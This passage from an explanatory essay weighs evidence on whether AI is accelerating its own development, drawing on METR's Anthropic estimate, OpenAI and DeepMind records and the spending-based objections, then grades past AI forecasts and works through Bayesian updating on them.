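This evidence avoids two weaknesses of the Anthropic study, since nobody designed pretraining loss as an exam and a developer can't easily improve it by training on particular questions. It isn't direct evidence of the cause, though, because a much larger training run, better data or a clever idea from a human researcher would also lower the loss. The test text is OpenAI's own code, and if the sample includes recent code, some of the improvement may come from models predicting text that similar models wrote. OpenAI also wrote in its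 post that an avalanche of AI-made advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, which suggests that the company doesn't think it happened in 2026. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, OpenAI urged other developers to publish the same record and proposed using it to monitor the pace of the whole field.

Google DeepMind reported in October that its internal capability index had risen steadily, with no significant speed-up from AI, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment in its organisation.

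In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, now the lab's chief, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been describing models newer than those in the October report, and an executive's remark is weaker evidence than an index. But both accounts can be true. If every advance is harder than the last, a company needs ever more research effort to keep a steady pace, and AI may have supplied the increase. A flat growth rate therefore doesn't show that AI contributes nothing. The October report doesn't show what Google's pace would have been without AI, and nobody outside the company can tell.

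### More money and more chips

Sceptics have mostly questioned whether AI is the reason progress is faster. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they show that each unit of progress takes more research spending than the last, and use an economic model to conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. On this reading, companies are moving faster because they are spending much more.

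Their result is mainly about b, the rate at which further gains get harder. A high b makes runaway growth less likely, but ruling it out requires comparing b with a. We would also expect cost per unit to rise if AI were doing more of the research, because companies have to buy compute to run that AI. The spending figures do leave METR with something to explain, however, since Anthropic's budget has grown very quickly. Dean Ball, an analyst who recently joined OpenAI, writes in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that colleagues at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made the same point in a personal capacity.

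Tadepalli (2026) makes the objection precise in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute that trains models, but not in research compute, and a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more research compute to test them. Once Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Greenblatt's formula gives a similar answer. If labour and research compute grow in the same proportion, labour accounts for 55% of their joint effect, which reduces METR's 80% to 44%.

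AI also deserves credit for the extra chips already bought, because without its ideas there would have been no reason to buy them. But a forecast depends on whether the process can repeat. Better software can let the same chips run more AI researchers within weeks, while new chips depend on factories and power stations. If Tadepalli is right, over half of the present acceleration depends on extra chips, which AI cannot yet supply by itself.

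Revenue, which some forecasters use as a sign of acceleration, is even harder to interpret. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI grew three- to fourfold a year throughout and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total accelerated because Anthropic's share of it rose.

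### Naam's weak loop

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, grants that AI already helps improve itself and expects it will eventually do so without people. But he argues that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself". He points to diminishing returns, the exponentially growing resources needed to keep progress steady, and how often agents need help. Inside OpenAI, agents succeeded alone on 86% of tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. In Anthropic's records, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously.

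The last two facts concern how much research AI can do by itself today, which may change quickly. Diminishing returns are the more lasting part of the case. If "5–10 times too weak" means that a is between a tenth and a fifth of b, then by the long-run formula the loop makes software progress only 1.11 to 1.25 times as fast. METR estimated AI's contribution at Anthropic at about 1.7x.

The two estimates may still be compatible, because a loop can give a large push at first and still be weak in the long run. When agents become good enough to be useful, research labour jumps and progress speeds up. After that, if a is much smaller than b, the gain fades as new ideas become harder to find. If a = 0.2 and b = 1, the whole 1.7x is treated as a single jump in software progress, and software efficiency had been doubling every eight months before it, half of the extra speed would disappear in six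 or seven months. If Naam is right, Anthropic's pace should therefore fall back during 2027 unless better models keep providing new jumps. METR's failure to find a bottleneck at Anthropic suggests otherwise, though METR was not confident and its view of the possible limits changed several times during the study.

Naam also wrote that he saw no sign of acceleration. Six weeks later, METR published evidence of it from models he could not have seen. He had warned that he might be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His estimate of the loop's strength uses public data from earlier models, so the Anthropic figures are a good reason to revise it upwards, but they don't show that it is wrong by a factor of five.

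### Separating AI from money

An experiment inside one company could separate the effect of better AI from the effect of more research compute. The company would randomly assign comparable research problems to four groups of teams. Two groups would use the newest AI and two would use a model from a year earlier, and within each pair one group would have twice the research compute of the other. The experiment would measure software efficiency as the compute needed to reach a fixed loss on a fixed text, which buying more chips for the final training run can't improve.

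Greenblatt's formula predicts that if the newest AI triples research labour compared with the older model, it should make progress 1.8 times as fast, and that doubling research compute should make progress 1.4 times as fast. If the newest AI adds only 20% to labour, it should make progress only 1.1 times as fast, while the effect of compute stays the same. Even a rough result would distinguish these cases, as long as the groups did not share their discoveries. In METR's contest to train a small language model, AI beat people only on small budgets. That contest already controls spending in this way, but at a scale of thousands of dollars.

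Random assignment would be difficult because a company racing its competitors would have to withhold its best tool from some of its researchers for months, and those researchers might refuse, as METR's programmers did. It would be easier for companies to publish software efficiency, research compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents every quarter. These records can't replace random assignment, because all four tend to rise together. But they would show whether efficiency gains keep accelerating when growth in research compute does not, and after several doublings forecasters could use them to measure a and b instead of guessing.

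## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Companies don't yet publish records of that kind, so anyone choosing between current forecasts also has to look at how earlier ones did. In October 2026, Todd scored forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself, and found that forecasts had lagged behind AI progress for 18 months.

| Question | Whose forecast | Forecast | What happened |
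|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming) | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
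| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd made his two benchmark forecasts in August 2025, when he joined the LEAP panel, and both were more bullish than most. He says he made two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread low scores. On a steady exponential trend, a score takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so a gain of two points can mean that a benchmark is a few doublings from being solved.

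The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 gave a median date of 2054, but OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem 28 years before then. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted this progress. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

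Company leaders, by contrast, mostly predicted events slightly too early. Todd found that someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. Multiplying the wait in Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of powerful AI by the same factor of one to three would put its arrival between late 2026 and about the end of 2030. But Todd's rule is based on short-term predictions, and nobody knows whether it holds for longer ones.

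### What forecasters got right

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees that it has had no large effect on either. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly come true, and he finds the absence of disruption more puzzling as a result. It would puzzle Narayanan and Kapoor less, since they expect organisations to adapt slowly.

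People who follow AI closely also forecast benchmark scores well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in AI careers, forecast scores for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were nearly exact on a set of machine-learning research problems, too high on a set of software fixes (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and too low on cybersecurity puzzles (62% forecast, 82% actual).

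The forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined revenue of $16 billion a year, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, yet as a group they still underestimated how much customers would pay.

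### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it put numbers and dates on many events leading up to its main forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared each number with what happened and expressed the result as a pace, where 100% means that events are keeping up with the scenario. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%, and later raised it to 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%.

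The scenario was too fast on several points. It had coding agents scoring 85% on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. It had the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication, but OpenAI reached that value six months after publication. It gave that company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, and the real lead was at most about two months. AI has also received less public attention than it did in the scenario, and China has not merged its AI projects.

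The story underestimated how fast AI revenue would grow. In it, the largest AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's actual annualized revenue that month was around $65 billion.

The overall pace figure depends on how the graders combine these results. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, because seven of the 15 were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. The group's own estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure that matters most to the scenario, was only 17% of what it had predicted.

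By November that measure had gone from the worst to one of the best. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's help with research grew very suddenly, the earlier estimates were too low, or METR's estimate is too high. Naam's data on real work at OpenAI and Google suggest that the scenario is too fast.

Outside graders have disagreed about how to measure a delay. In October 2025 *Checking in on AI-2027* found progress about a month behind the scenario. The scenario had forecast a score of 65% by August on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and the best model reached 62% at the end of September on a revised version of the test. Readers replied that August was only four months after the scenario's publication, so a delay of a month or more meant that progress was at least 20% to 25% slower than forecast.

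A scenario like *AI 2027* should run somewhat ahead of events even if the probabilities behind it are right, because it depicts roughly the most likely development at each point, and the most likely date on a curve with a long tail of later dates is earlier than the median. Actual progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace is therefore close to what those probabilities implied, and is not a sign that they were too bullish.

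### Older forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters were already underestimating AI in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. They stopped on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer, including four about AI tests.

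| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, the 57-subject exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same tournament participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about all technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Over all 38 questions, individual superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more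 accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat that rule either.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", the best-known AGI forecast of its time, used comparisons such as the computing power of the brain to estimate how much compute AGI would need, and then estimated when companies could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with predicting the boom in data centres, but considers its central date, in the 2050s, about twenty years too late. The main error was Cotra's assumption that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at her rate and 243-fold at the actual rate, so she was too low by a factor of about 65. She had taken her rate largely from an old image-recognition task, on which researchers had already found most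 of the easy improvements.

That verdict is based on comparing her date with current forecasts, since AGI hasn't arrived. If AGI arrived in 2052, the 2020 report would look very accurate and its critics would look mistaken.

### Forecasts that were too early

Other forecasts have expected change too soon. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. He was roughly right about what the software would learn to do, but it did not replace radiologists. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation that cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans, and that he had based his view of the whole profession on one former student who only interpreted scans.

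AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted five settled forecasts in August, and only one of them, an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, had come true. The misses were Hinton's forecast, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site collects the loudest predictions, so its one-in-five success rate is weak evidence about company leaders' forecasts in general. Some of these misses were also delays. In October 2026, for example, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code.

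*2025 in AI predictions* records another near miss. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. He was off by nine months, while the typical AI researcher was off by 28 years. The same post marks as correct Marcus's prediction that no system would solve more than four tasks on a list of hard challenges by the end of 2025, though he was wrong about mathematics.

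Many confident statements about when AGI will arrive are too vague to grade. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) collected several from early that year. Hassabis thought AGI was "probably a handful of years away", and Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build it, without giving a date. Amodei expected models to get "better than us at almost everything" over the next two or three years, a period that ends by January 2028.

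"Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* counts three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four are open or too early to judge.

### From benchmarks to AGI dates

Being right about benchmarks does not show that a forecaster is right about AGI. In the survey of 2025 forecasts, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. According to Epoch AI, Lifland and Erdil disagree about how much benchmark scores matter for AGI, so they can expect similar scores and still have median AGI forecasts many years apart. In the 2022 tournament, too, participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

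The forecasting errors are also correlated. Results on FrontierMath, competition programming and the Olympiad all improved faster than expected, largely because companies learned to train models on problems with checkable answers. A superforecaster who did not foresee this would get all three wrong.

People may also never agree on how to score an AGI forecast. The 2022 tournament's AGI question depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that superforecasters gave this about a 21% chance by 2050. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 to AI that could cheaply replace human labour or change the economy as much. An event can't be less likely by a later date, so they must have been judging different events. About 26% of them put the chance of AGI by 2070 at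 50% or more, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, almost the same deadline.

### How far a surprise should move a forecast

A surprise shifts weight between two views of the world just as it does between two forecasters. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a fast world, in which AI soon speeds up its own development a great deal, and 70% to a slow one. They then see a large acceleration that had a 60% chance in the fast world and a 10% chance in the slow one. The new chance of the fast world is

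(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.25 = 72%

Suppose also that AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2030 in the fast world and a 10% chance in the slow one. The overall chance by 2030 then rises from 28% to 53%, which moves the median to about 2030, even though the forecaster's estimates for each world haven't changed.

If no acceleration had appeared, the chance of the fast world would have fallen to 0.12 ÷ 0.75, or 16%. The forecaster had given the acceleration a 25% chance, and a quarter of 72% plus three quarters of 16% is 30%, the original forecast. Someone who expects the news to raise their forecast, or to lower it, should therefore change the forecast before the news arrives. Mowshowitz's complaint about November is based on this reasoning, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months.

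The result depends heavily on the 10%.

| Chance of the observation in the slow world | Chance of the fast world afterwards |
|---|---|
| 5% | 84% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 30% | 46% |
| 60% | 30% |

One of the lower rows suits readers who doubt the measurement, or who think extra research compute or a new training method could easily have produced the same acceleration. Mother Jones reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic while relying on the company's cooperation.

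Forecasters can easily update too far by counting related surprises separately. Three independent observations, each six times as likely in the fast world, would raise the forecaster's probability of that world from 30% to 99%. If all three had one cause, the probability should rise only to about 72%.

Kokotajlo's case is harder because November's speed-up had less than a 4% chance under his own August model. The speed-up could have been luck, but it is also evidence against the model. Suppose he had been 80% sure of that model and 20% sure of another under which the speed-up had a 30% chance. After November, the probability of the other model would have risen from 20% to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.032), or about 65%.

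How far his date should move then depends on which other explanation is correct. If AI helps research more than his model assumed, AGI comes sooner. If Anthropic's gains came mostly from a burst of spending on experiments, or if METR's estimate is too high, much of the shift in his forecast should reverse as later measurements come in.
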